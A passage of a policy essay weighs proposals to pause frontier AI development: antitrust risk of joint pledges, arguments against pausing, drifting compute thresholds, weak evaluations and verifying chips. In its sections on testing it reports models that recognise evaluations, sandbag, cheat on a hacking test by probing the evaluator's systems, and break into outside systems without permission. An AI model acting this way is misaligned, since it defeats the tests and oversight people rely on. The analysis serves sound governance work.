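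The pause would be broad. Developers would also restrict access to similar models already on the market and stop publishing research that could help others build one. They could not withdraw a model whose weights they had published, so they would have to keep the weights of frontier models private. Alaga and Schuett want pauses to be rare because they are intrusive, but they don't say where to set the threshold or which models count as "similar". If Heron failed a test of hacking ability, whether one rival or all of them had to stop would depend on the definition of "similar".

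They describe four versions of the scheme, in which progressively more of the authority lies outside the companies.

| Version | Who runs the tests | What makes companies comply | Who lets work resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers or a third party | Public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | A contract with financial penalties | The developers together |
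| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | Agreements with the auditor, which monitors them | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator with powers to investigate and fine | The regulator |

Alaga and Schuett consider a voluntary pause the easiest version to start but the worst for society, because a single company that refuses to take part might be enough to cause severe harm. A contract would bind companies more firmly, but courts in many countries rarely force a party to do what it promised, so a company could pay the penalty and continue development. If a delay would cost the company $5 billion and the penalty is $1 billion, continuing is cheaper, not counting the damage to its reputation.

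They think the mutual auditor is close to the best balance between what is desirable and what is realistic. The auditor gives every model the same tests, and the developer of a model that fails does not decide when the pause ends. They also discuss letting companies choose different auditors, which might be easier to agree on. But companies that had fallen behind might then want to trigger a pause to catch up. An auditor would also have to be very careful, because testing whether a model can do something dangerous often means getting it to try.

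### The problem with competition law

A joint pause might break competition law. American law prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies that lose a private lawsuit over such an agreement pay three times the damages. The EU has a similar prohibition.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law when they agree to limit competition. In 1978, the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from bidding against each other on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to shoddy and dangerous buildings. The Court held that the law does not let an industry decide that competition itself is bad for the public. AI companies that agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a fairly similar argument.

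Alaga and Schuett think that separate agreements with a third party, such as the industry's Frontier Model Forum, might avoid the problem, though they stress that they are not experts in competition law. This looks too optimistic, because American courts can treat separate contracts as a single conspiracy if each company signs on the understanding that its rivals will too. In 2000, an appeals court upheld such a finding against the retailer Toys "R" Us, which had persuaded toy makers one by one to restrict sales to discount warehouses. A mutual auditor would be useful because each company would expect the others to be bound. A narrow safety standard, set by an independent body with published criteria, would be more likely to avoid the problem, since courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition.

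The first and last versions of the scheme carry the least legal risk. A company that reads a rival's public warning and independently decides to stop has not agreed to anything, and a company that stops because a regulator orders it to is obeying the law. The two versions in between, including the one Alaga and Schuett prefer, carry the most legal risk.

Governments can remove the antitrust risk of a joint pledge. The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, lets the US government sponsor voluntary agreements between competitors and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this power in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, published in October 2026, likewise proposed combining "collective action among frontier labs" with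 government measures to support coordination and monitoring. A joint pledge of this kind would be slower to arrange than the pause OpenAI announced overnight in August, because the companies would have to wait for the government.

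## The case against pausing

On 18 September 2026, six weeks after OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra, Jensen Huang told CBS News that the industry should develop AI as fast as it can, whatever anyone else does. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that most frontier companies train on. He put the chance that AI ends the world by 2030 at zero (Dina 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). He added that speed should not mean releasing unsafe products (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Rejects AI Slowdown*).

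Nvidia would lose a lot of money in a long pause, but opponents of pausing also include people with no financial stake in AI, some of whom take the risk of catastrophe seriously. They argue that a pause would delay great benefits, help authoritarian governments and anyone who broke the agreement, and give too much power to whoever grants permission to continue. Many also think the evidence of danger is too weak to justify a pause.

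### Delayed cures and lost growth

Amodei rejects a pause partly because of AI's potential benefits. In a well-known 2024 essay, he predicted that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right, each year of delay would mean more deaths from diseases that AI would have cured.

A pause could also slow economic growth. Martin cites a projection that AI investment will account for as much as 2.5 percent of American GDP in 2027. AI stocks fell in September after company leaders merely called for a slower pace.

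A rough calculation can compare these benefits with the risk of extinction. About 62 million people die each year. Suppose, very generously, that frontier AI would soon prevent all of those deaths and that a pause would delay this by a year. With more than 8 billion people alive, the pause would still save more lives on average than the delay would lose if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, a cut of less than 0.1 percentage points would be enough.

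This counts only people alive today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calculated two decades ago that, for a utilitarian who also counts future generations, cutting existential risk by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than 10 million years. So besides pointing to the benefits, an opponent of pausing has to believe that the risk is tiny or that a pause would barely reduce it.

Supporters of a pause accept that it could come too early. The campaign group PauseAI answers in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* that the danger is already large enough to justify one. It also cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice that people facing an uncertain deadline should act as if it were the earliest possible one. That rule is too strong, because it ignores what would be lost by stopping early and would have justified a pause at any time since 2023.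 A better reply is that most proposals leave existing models in use, and MIRI's draft treaty allows exceptions for medical technology.

Safety research might also suffer. The 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire* argued that researchers learn to align models by testing their ideas on them and correcting the mistakes. A pause then would have left them with nothing more powerful than GPT-4 to test. Researchers can learn more from the failures of today's models, so the objection is weaker now, but it would grow stronger again if a halt lasted decades.

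The argument that pausing would delay AI's benefits, such as new cures, applies to any effective pause, and most strongly to a worldwide treaty. When one company pauses, its customers can buy from a rival, so its pledge delays very few cures.

### An advantage for whoever keeps going

Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, argues against pausing in *Press Play To Continue*, which he addresses to people who already fear a catastrophe. He published it in spring 2026, a week after Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop data centre construction.

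Leicht thinks AI is developing under unusually good conditions. Researchers have found new techniques about as soon as there was enough computing power to use them, so there is no large stock of idle chips that would let a sudden discovery speed up progress sharply. Several private companies compete at the frontier, instead of one government or monopolist. Democracies control most of the supply chain. Leicht writes "I like our hand" and doesn't want to risk changing these conditions.

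One critic of a pause expects that if the United States paused alone, computing power, money and talent would move abroad, where American voters and legislators have no say. A treaty could prevent this only if nearly every country joined. A single country that refused could attract the investment and become a haven for AI development. Its government might also gain votes by defying the United States, which has become unpopular in much of the world.

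In the "Second Best Is Worst" section of his essay, Leicht argues that a unilateral pause would probably come before a treaty. A pause could pass Congress only with support from people who worry about jobs, the environment or the power of technology companies, and these people outnumber those who worry about extinction. They could claim a victory with a domestic moratorium before the next presidential primaries and leave the treaty for later.

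*Contra Leicht on AI pauses*, a reply from a supporter of a pause, objects that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, not just rearrange it. It also argues that who leads the race matters little, because the race will probably end in extinction either way. It predicts that American security officials would oppose a unilateral pause so strongly that the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one.

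Leicht replied in the comments, conceding that his essay had not properly explained why a pause would change who develops advanced AI. He argued that the present companies would suffer heavy financial losses, but everyone would know that advanced AI was feasible, and determined people would look for ways to build it that a pause movement could not see. He also doubted that campaigners could be strong enough to win a pause but too weak to stop security officials from delaying it.

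Leicht seems right about the politics, since the ban that Sanders and Casar introduced in September would not wait for a treaty. The data centre bill would at least ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, but Leicht points out that supply chains can move and a lot of computing power is already abroad. But these are objections to one country pausing alone. They don't show that the United States and China would be worse off under a treaty that bound both from the start, unless one could cheat without being caught.

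The problem is worse for company pledges, because even a rival in the same city can carry on. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026) warns that the world would face "almost as much risk" if even one major developer defected from an agreement to slow down. Anthropic gave much the same reason for dropping its own pledge.

As an alternative to a pause, Leicht proposed starting with transparency rules and whistleblower protections, then adding independent audits, and finally passing "surgical" laws for whatever problems the auditors found. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* asks what should happen if the audits show that a system is too dangerous, a question Leicht's essay doesn't really answer.

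By November, Leicht had come closer to supporting a pause. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026), he still thinks that "halting AI progress and then resuming it in a worse position" would be a "blunder", but he now wants governments to be able to slow development down. He expects that the "but China" objection will no longer stop American politicians from acting alone. One tool he wants governments to prepare is a safety gate, a standard that developers must meet before going further. A company that can't meet it has to stop until it can, so a safety gate is in effect a triggered pause.

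### Power for whoever grants permission

Another objection is about how officials would use the power to stop development. In *The problem with pausing data centers* (April 2026), Koopman and Frazier argue that limiting computing power just "rations progress through politics" and doesn't provide more time for safety. They think whoever controls permission would do the rationing.

An official who decides which training runs may go ahead could favour a party's donors or punish a company for criticising the government. A pause could also protect the companies that were ahead when it began. Under MIRI's draft, for example, existing large models could keep running, but a start-up would have little chance of training a competitor.

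Some people on the left are also unhappy with a moratorium, but for nearly the opposite reason to Koopman and Frazier, who fear that politicians would have too much control over AI. Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) objects that the public would still have too little control. It calls blocking data centres "a tempting shortcut" and argues that the real challenge is to build democratic oversight.

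Even some supporters of restraint worry that it could concentrate power. Carlsmith thinks people should try hard to become able to restrain AI development, but one of his main concerns is that many international schemes would concentrate power and centralise development, especially if they allow safety research to continue and let officials approve further steps.

MIRI replies that superintelligence without a treaty would concentrate power far more than a treaty would, but this depends on one company reaching superintelligence well before the others. Leicht would probably dispute that, since he thinks competition for staff and customers keeps the companies in check.

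The objection is most convincing against rules that leave a lot to an official's judgement. An inspector can hand out far more favours under the rule "Nobody may train a model that poses an unacceptable risk" than under "Nobody may train a model above 10²⁴ FLOP". But the flexible rule can let safe models through, so a government can't remove the discretion without also stopping harmless work. Even under a fixed limit, someone has to watch the data centres and decide when to lift the limit.

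All of this applies far more to treaties and national laws than to company pledges, because a company that stops its own work gains no power over anyone else. But if the leading companies made a joint pledge, appointed an auditor, and persuaded cloud providers to deal only with members, they could keep newcomers out in the name of safety.

### Weak evidence of catastrophe

Most people would accept these drawbacks to avoid a likely catastrophe, so the case against pausing depends largely on whether one is likely. Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, has called the fear of one a "distraction" and said it is "not grounded on science" (Ruberry, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang dismisses AI fears as ‘distraction’*).

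At a conference that September, Huang listed predictions about AI that he said had failed, according to 龙's *黄仁勋发声*, a report in Chinese. Radiologists were supposed to disappear within five years, but hospitals need more of them than ever. AI was going to write 90 percent of code within a year and eliminate half of entry-level jobs even sooner. Some people had considered the language models GPT-2 and Llama 3 too dangerous to release.

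The list of predictions is a fair warning about confident forecasts, but most of it concerns jobs, and a forecaster who was wrong about radiologists may still be right about cyberattacks. The prediction about code looks more late than wrong, since Claude now writes much of Anthropic's code.

Huang also thinks people have turned "recursive self-improvement" into a frightening phrase for a set of reasonable engineering ideas. He argues that a company can use them internally as long as it evaluates and tests each product before release. But testing before release doesn't prevent a model from causing harm inside the company or by breaking out of it, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

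The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic tries to revive the AI pause* (2026) bases its case on what has happened since a 2023 open letter called for a pause on giant AI experiments. Three years later, it notes, "humans are still around" and American unemployment is 4.3 percent. This is weak evidence about future models, since the fear was always about systems more capable than those of the time. In June, the article also claimed that most pessimists had retreated from predicting extinction to predicting mass unemployment. But in September, as Martin describes, the former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, echoed the warning.

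The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more careful argument, based mainly on the premise that people and organisations take a long time to change how they work, however capable the technology is. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society, rather than to a new species. In a later guide to the essay, they stressed that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. In slides of the same title, Narayanan wrote that the transformation would happen "over decades" and summed up the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

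They have since updated the view. In July, Narayanan wrote in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that the framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organisational change to set the pace in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They want many defences against AI's risks, centred on resilience, which they call "the most neglected component today".

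One reply is that slow organisations may not hold AI back for much longer. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the dispute depends entirely on whether AI can come to do everything people do, including managing other AIs. If it can, a company run by AI would not have to wait for human managers to adapt. Even if adoption stays slow, it delays the benefits of AI more reliably than it delays an attack. A hospital has to decide to use an AI system before it can benefit from one, but OpenAI's agents got into Hugging Face without its permission.

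Some of the arguments against a pause are hard to combine. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that AI is a normal technology, which society adopts slowly, then stopping work on new models for a year would delay few benefits, because people would still be learning to use the old ones. A pause would delay the most benefits if AI could transform medicine within a few years, but a technology that fast is harder to dismiss as normal.

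Weak evidence of danger is a strong argument against an immediate halt but a much weaker one against a triggered pause, since the trigger should never be met if Huang's estimate of zero risk is correct. A badly designed test could still raise a false alarm and stop useful work unnecessarily. Dina noted that, weeks before the CBS interview, Huang himself had said companies should pause or pace their work if they felt out of control. That is close to accepting a company pledge, as long as the company decides for itself when it has lost control.

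## Can danger be measured in time to stop?

Jensen Huang's advice that companies should pause if they feel out of control assumes that a company would know when it had lost control. Every triggered pause similarly depends on somebody noticing the danger while stopping can still help.

OpenAI's handling of Astra is the best evidence that danger can be measured in time to stop. The company paused some of the work more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model had reached a critical level of hacking ability. A rule that required confirmation first would have allowed that work to continue in the meantime. But hacking is one of the easier dangers to test, because an attempt to break into a browser either works or it doesn't. Nobody has such a clear test of whether a model would try to escape human control.

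### Why compute thresholds drift

A compute threshold needs no such test, but it drifts as algorithms improve.

If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of *g* every year, then after *t* years a limit of *C* permits models that would once have taken *C* × *g*ᵗ. With *g* = 3, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP permits, after three years, models that would once have taken 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is more than twice the compute of Heron, the imaginary model that MIRI's treaty would have banned outright.

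The value of *g* is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. How long a limit lasts depends heavily on where in that range the true figure falls.

| Compute needed halves every | *g* | After three years, a 10²⁴ limit permits what once took | A tenfold safety margin lasts |
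|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 3.9 years |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 2.2 years |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.4 years |

The last column assumes that regulators set the limit at a tenth of the compute that is dangerous today.

These estimates also come from a period when people did nearly all the research. If AI models sped up research so that three years of progress in algorithms took one year, a *g* of 3 would become 27, and the tenfold margin would last about eight months.

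Regulators can lower the limit to keep up, but eventually they would be unable to enforce it. With *g* = 3, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 3.7 × 10²² after three years. Sixteen H100 chips can do that much computing in about a month, and MIRI's draft lets people own that many without monitoring. A few years later, the limit would apply to computers that inspectors couldn't realistically track. This is the strongest practical argument for MIRI's unpopular ban on research into better algorithms. If the ban brought *g* down to 1.5, an unchanged limit would permit only about 3.4 times as much effective computing after three years.

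The link between compute and capability might also weaken. Scholefield and colleagues report researchers' objection that "scaling laws", the regular improvement of models as developers add compute, are patterns in past data and not laws of nature. Lennart Heim and Koessler therefore treat a compute threshold as an "initial filter" for choosing which models to examine. A weaker link would do less damage to a filter than to a ban, because regulators can set a filter very low. Setting it too low would lead to some unnecessary audits, whereas a ban at the same level would stop harmless work.

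### What a test result is worth

Testers must then evaluate each model the filter selects, and their results are harder to interpret than a FLOP count. Scholefield and colleagues note that a small change to the wording of a prompt can significantly change a score, and that testers cannot anticipate every way in which a model might cause harm. They quote the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which accepts that evaluations can't yet "certify" a system as safe.

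An example shows how much a test's quality matters. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 models at some stage of development are dangerous, and that a test wrongly flags 5 percent of the 800 safe ones.

If the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous models, it flags 180 of them, along with 40 safe ones. It clears the other 20 dangerous models and 760 safe ones. A cleared model therefore has a 20 in 780 chance of being dangerous, or about 2.6 percent. If the test catches only half of the dangerous models, it clears the other 100 along with the same 760 safe ones, and the chance rises to about 12 percent.

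| | Test catches 90% of dangerous models | Test catches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flagged model is dangerous | 82% | 71% |
| Chance that a cleared model is dangerous | 2.6% | 12% |

The worse test makes an all-clear much less reassuring, but an alarm is still almost as strong a sign of danger as before. A regulator with a mediocre test should therefore take an alarm seriously but not rely much on an all-clear.

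An alarm still doesn't prove danger, because even with the better test, nearly one flagged model in five is safe. How convincing an alarm is also depends on what people believed beforehand. When the better test flags a model, a government that thinks 20 percent of such models are dangerous should raise its estimate to 82 percent, while one that starts at 1 percent should raise its estimate only to about 15 percent. Both would be reasoning correctly from the same result, but they might disagree about whether to pause. China and the United States could have this disagreement even if they agreed on every detail of the test, unless the treaty required a pause whenever a model was flagged, however each government interpreted the result.

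A test would have to be very good for its all-clear to be reliable. In this example, it would have to catch more than 96 percent of dangerous models to bring the remaining chance of danger below 1 percent. Testers could also combine several weaker tests. If a model passed two tests that each caught half of dangerous models, the remaining chance of danger would be about 6.5 percent, but only if the tests' mistakes were unrelated. A model that passes one test because it recognises that it is being tested will probably recognise the next one too.

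### Models that recognise tests

According to CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), AISI reported in December 2025 that models could deliberately underperform, or "sandbag", when prompted to. At the time, it had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

Models now suspect tests much of the time. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. AISI also found that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor in general, a danger it had explored with 25 experts for AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*

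A model can suspect it is being tested without behaving differently because of it. If it thought everything was a test, including its ordinary work for customers, its behaviour in tests would be a good guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Tests can mislead when the model can tell them apart from ordinary work.

There are some signs that models can tell when they are being tested. *Pacing will look great in most worlds* (Iyer, 2026) collects figures from companies' system cards (the reports they publish with new models) and from AISI's testing. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of test runs, compared with 0.76 percent of real internal sessions. Figures for Claude Opus 4.6 suggest that counting only a model's spontaneous remarks about being tested can be misleading. Those remarks fell from 11 to 2.3 percent, but the model's detection of tests when asked afterwards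 rose from 12.5 to 45.5 percent.

The better test in the example becomes as weak as the worse one if enough dangerous models recognise it. Suppose it catches 90 percent of the dangerous models that don't recognise it, but half of all dangerous models recognise it and behave well. It then catches only 45 percent of dangerous models, and a model it clears has nearly a 13 percent chance of being dangerous, even though the test itself hasn't changed.

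White-box access partly solves this problem, because further training can bring out an ability that a model has hidden. Training reveals less about intentions. It can show that a model is able to sabotage research, but not whether the model would do so when there was no sign of monitoring.

Models can also inflate their scores by cheating. AISI built a monitor to detect cheating in its evaluations and treats the number of attempts detected as a minimum, because the monitor may have missed some. In one hacking test, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. Cheating might make a model wrongly appear to have a dangerous skill, though regulators would have other reasons to worry about a model that behaved like this.

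### Putting a figure on risk

A risk threshold is even harder to apply, because someone also has to judge the safeguards. Anthropic's risk reports show how a company might do this.

*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025) put the risk of misaligned models contributing to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) raised the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, but noted that the evidence might still support a rating of very low.

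The August rating rests on eight claims. Among other things, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and "very unlikely" to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic argues that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. It says the argument could fail, for example, if models recognise evaluations more often than it believes, or if their abilities or tendencies change suddenly as they get larger.

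Claims like these would be difficult to compare with a numerical limit. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 1 percent and "somewhat likely" to mean 80 percent, which leaves a risk of 0.2 percent if a catastrophe follows whenever the safeguards fail. Another might choose 5 percent and 60 percent, which leaves 2 percent. Both readings are ordinary, but only the first puts the company below a limit of 1 percent. Putting numbers in the report would remove the ambiguity, but it would not make anyone more certain that the numbers were right.

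METR, which Anthropic has since given access similar to that of its own employees, reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

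That last doubt is the most serious for a risk threshold, because a regulator learns very little from a rating of "low" if the company's methods would have produced it whether or not the risk was low. And if the models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do serious harm, they will become less safe as they improve, even if nothing else changes.

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during Anthropic's review. Examples in the internal version made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so outsiders who read only the public version would probably have been too optimistic about the monitoring.

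In May, METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier risk report, from February, and reached a similar verdict on the danger that Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model could automate research. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought Anthropic had not shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey, and its summary had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it was persuaded by other evidence, including its own evaluations and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a major field.

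Relying on the absence of public reports was a reasonable way to judge a model that had already been in use for some time. It would not have worked before release, when the public had not yet had a chance to report anything.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks the whole field is at this stage. She supports outside audits in principle but worries that people are "putting the cart before the horse". Companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that an auditor could check, and they may have trained their models to do well on alignment benchmarks without making them any safer. She finds it hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for the next few months. If a treaty required the risk to stay below 1 percent, the institutes would have no accepted way to apply that limit.

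### How much warning to expect

Suppose that testers do eventually get the right answer. They may still get it too late.

In its August report, Anthropic also assessed whether its models were close to automating AI research, a danger for which it has an early warning threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 16 weeks after 15 July. It had far more access for this review than for the one in October, including to a private version of the report and extensive internal data.

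If a treaty had required a pause at that threshold, the pause might have been due in July. Four months later, the most thorough outside reviewers could say only that the models had plausibly crossed it. As with Heron, the evidence was too weak to settle the question. Anthropic says in the introduction that it had also changed its threshold for automated research since the previous report. Companies will sometimes have good reasons to change a threshold, but doing so makes it harder to establish when anyone crossed it.

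Incidents can go unnoticed for longer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' real systems during hacking tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the models were connected to the internet by mistake.

Anthropic found three of the cases by searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, and disclosed them on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, staff found some transcripts of sessions with internet access that the search had missed, including a fourth case, from January. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

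An incident that might have triggered a pause in January came to light about seven months later, and only because an outside group was going to look at the records. The wider search is reassuring about the number of incidents, but such a large search, done after the event, is not much use as a warning.

Capabilities can change a great deal in seven months. In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made up of game-like environments whose rules the player must discover. People could solve all of them, but frontier models scored under 1 percent. By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 79 percent, as Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

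That is an average gain of about 10 percentage points a month. Suppose a treaty used a test of some dangerous ability, with an early warning at 25 percent and a compulsory pause at 50 percent. If scores rose as quickly as they did on ARC-AGI-3, a developer would have about two and a half months between the warning and the pause. With tests every six months, the interval Anthropic adopted in 2024, a model could cross both thresholds between tests. A single new model might also jump from below the first threshold to above the second without any warning.

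ARC-AGI-3 shows that a score close to zero is poor evidence that a developer has years to prepare. But it doesn't measure danger, and progress on puzzles may be faster than progress on building weapons, which takes materials and practical skill.

The test also shows how easily an inspector could underestimate a model. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 percent on the standard setup and 100 percent on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. If the limit were 80 percent, an inspector who used only the standard setup would have wrongly concluded that the model was below it. The developer usually knows best how to get good results from its own model, and if a high score would trigger a pause, it has a reason not to share that knowledge.

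*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from METR on public models, concludes that models' ability to do AI research is rising quickly and becoming harder to measure. Part of the difficulty is the time it takes to build tests. Researchers can find out how hard a task is by timing skilled people on it, but once models can do a day's work, a test needs tasks that take people weeks. Newer models may outgrow such a test before anyone has finished building and timing it.

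### The dispute over safety cases

Westover (2026) explains in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* why the AI Futures Project now opposes pacing by safety cases. In the version he criticises, if a company's case for deploying a model doesn't convince outside auditors, the company must halt development until it has dealt with their objections.

Westover objects to this even if the auditors are always right. He imagines a "magic box" that shows whether deploying a model in a given way would directly cause harm. A company could pass this test and still have such poor security that a foreign government steals its algorithms and uses them to build something dangerous.

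Waiting for a warning before stopping might also be too late. Westover compares it to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake at the edge. Even a driver who knows exactly where the edge is should slow down earlier, because the brakes may be worse than expected. A sudden pause would also leave governments little time to negotiate. And rivals have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop later, whereas a company that slows down now has already made some of the sacrifice.

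Westover also argues that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model is safe once it is capable enough to be dangerous. Auditors would therefore rely on their own judgement, under heavy pressure to let development continue. Westover expects this to produce "safetywashing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. Auditors might also favour some companies, because it is hard to write down what a good safety case should contain.

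Evan Hubinger of Anthropic took a different position that month in *evhub's Shortform* (2022), his long-running thread on the forum LessWrong. He would rather slow development by blocking the internal use of new models than by moving compute away from capability research. According to elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, he mostly has in mind a system based on risk assessment. He has some experience of such assessments because he co-wrote Anthropic's internal review of its 2025 sabotage report.

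There is a good case for his approach, since it deals directly with the danger from internal use. Unlike a compute cap, it also rewards safety work, because a company that can show its model is safe gets to use it.

Westover's second argument can also support Hubinger's side. If nobody can make a convincing safety case for a dangerous model, auditors who apply the rule honestly will reject every attempt. The rule then becomes a halt, which is what the AI Futures Project eventually wants. To answer this, Westover has to argue that the auditors won't keep rejecting them. He also warns that the system might pause development for too long. This and his complaint that it would approve nearly everything could both be true of a system without an agreed standard, since the result would depend on who the auditors were and how much pressure they faced.

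Based on METR's October review, Anthropic could go ahead if a regulator had to show danger, but would have to stop if the company had to prove safety. A law that required companies to submit a safety case without saying how convincing it must be would let an auditor choose either outcome. Most auditors would probably choose not to halt a company with billions of dollars in revenue.

As a stopgap, Westover wants limits that don't depend on anyone's estimate of risk. He suggests barring AI models from AI research for six months after they are made, barring all models made after January 2026 from AI research, or cutting the compute for AI research to zero or to a tenth of its level at the end of 2026. The last option is much stricter in the long run than the 15 percent cap that Larsen and Dean propose, because the limit would not rise as companies bought more chips.

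Like Hubinger, elifland and romeo would keep a company's newest models away from AI research. They think compute caps are about as good as this restriction, or slightly better, and that combining the two would be best if politics allowed. A cap slows development immediately, while the restriction has more benefits in the long term. The remaining disagreement is over whether a model should be allowed back into research after an assessment or after a fixed time.

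Fixed limits seem the better basis at present, as the worked example shows. When tests are weak, a bad result is still reason to act, but a good result is much less reason for reassurance. A government could therefore slow every frontier company with a fixed rule and also stop a particular model after a bad test result or a failed safety case. A good result or a successful safety case would not exempt a company from the rule. Lifland sees many problems with letting officials block models, but he trusts them more than he trusts companies to weigh the public's interest against their own.

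## Can rival states check each other?

With a fixed limit on every frontier company, governments don't have to judge how dangerous each model is, but each government still has to know whether its rival is keeping to the limit. How sure it needs to be depends on what the rival would gain and lose by cheating.

Suppose a government gains *G* if it cheats undetected and loses *L* if the other side finds out. If the chance of detection is *p*, cheating is worth (1 − *p*) × *G* − *p* × *L* on average, which is zero or less when *p* is at least *G*/(*G* + *L*). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 40, a 20 percent chance of detection removes the average gain from cheating. This is why Wagman can accept imperfect checks.

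The formula is reassuring only if some penalty can outweigh the gain. A government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent military dominance might value it at 1,000 instead of 10, and deterring it would then require a 96 percent chance of detection. If it also expects to be too powerful to punish once it succeeds, only detection before that point could deter it. The expected loss might also be smaller, because the United States and China could each probably block a finding against itself under MIRI's draft treaty. If that cut the loss from 40 to 5, the required chance of detection would rise from 20 to 67 percent, even with a gain of only 10.

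The formula also leaves out fear and time. A government may cheat because it thinks its rival already is. And inspectors with a 5 percent monthly chance of finding a secret project have a 46 percent chance of finding it within a year, but only a 14 percent chance within three months.

### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the technical work into three parts: finding existing AI chips, tracking new ones, and making sure that known chips are not used for anything forbidden. They expect the search for existing chips to fail first as the amount of compute needed for a dangerous model shrinks.

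*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a proposal by MIRI researchers, would start the search for hidden chips by requiring owners to report their clusters. Officials would then compare the reports with several years of sales records from chip makers such as Nvidia and Huawei. Even a secret state project has probably bought its chips from a company that kept a record. But smuggling weakens this check, and smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China by 2025.

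Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has identified the sites of only 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think further tracing would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

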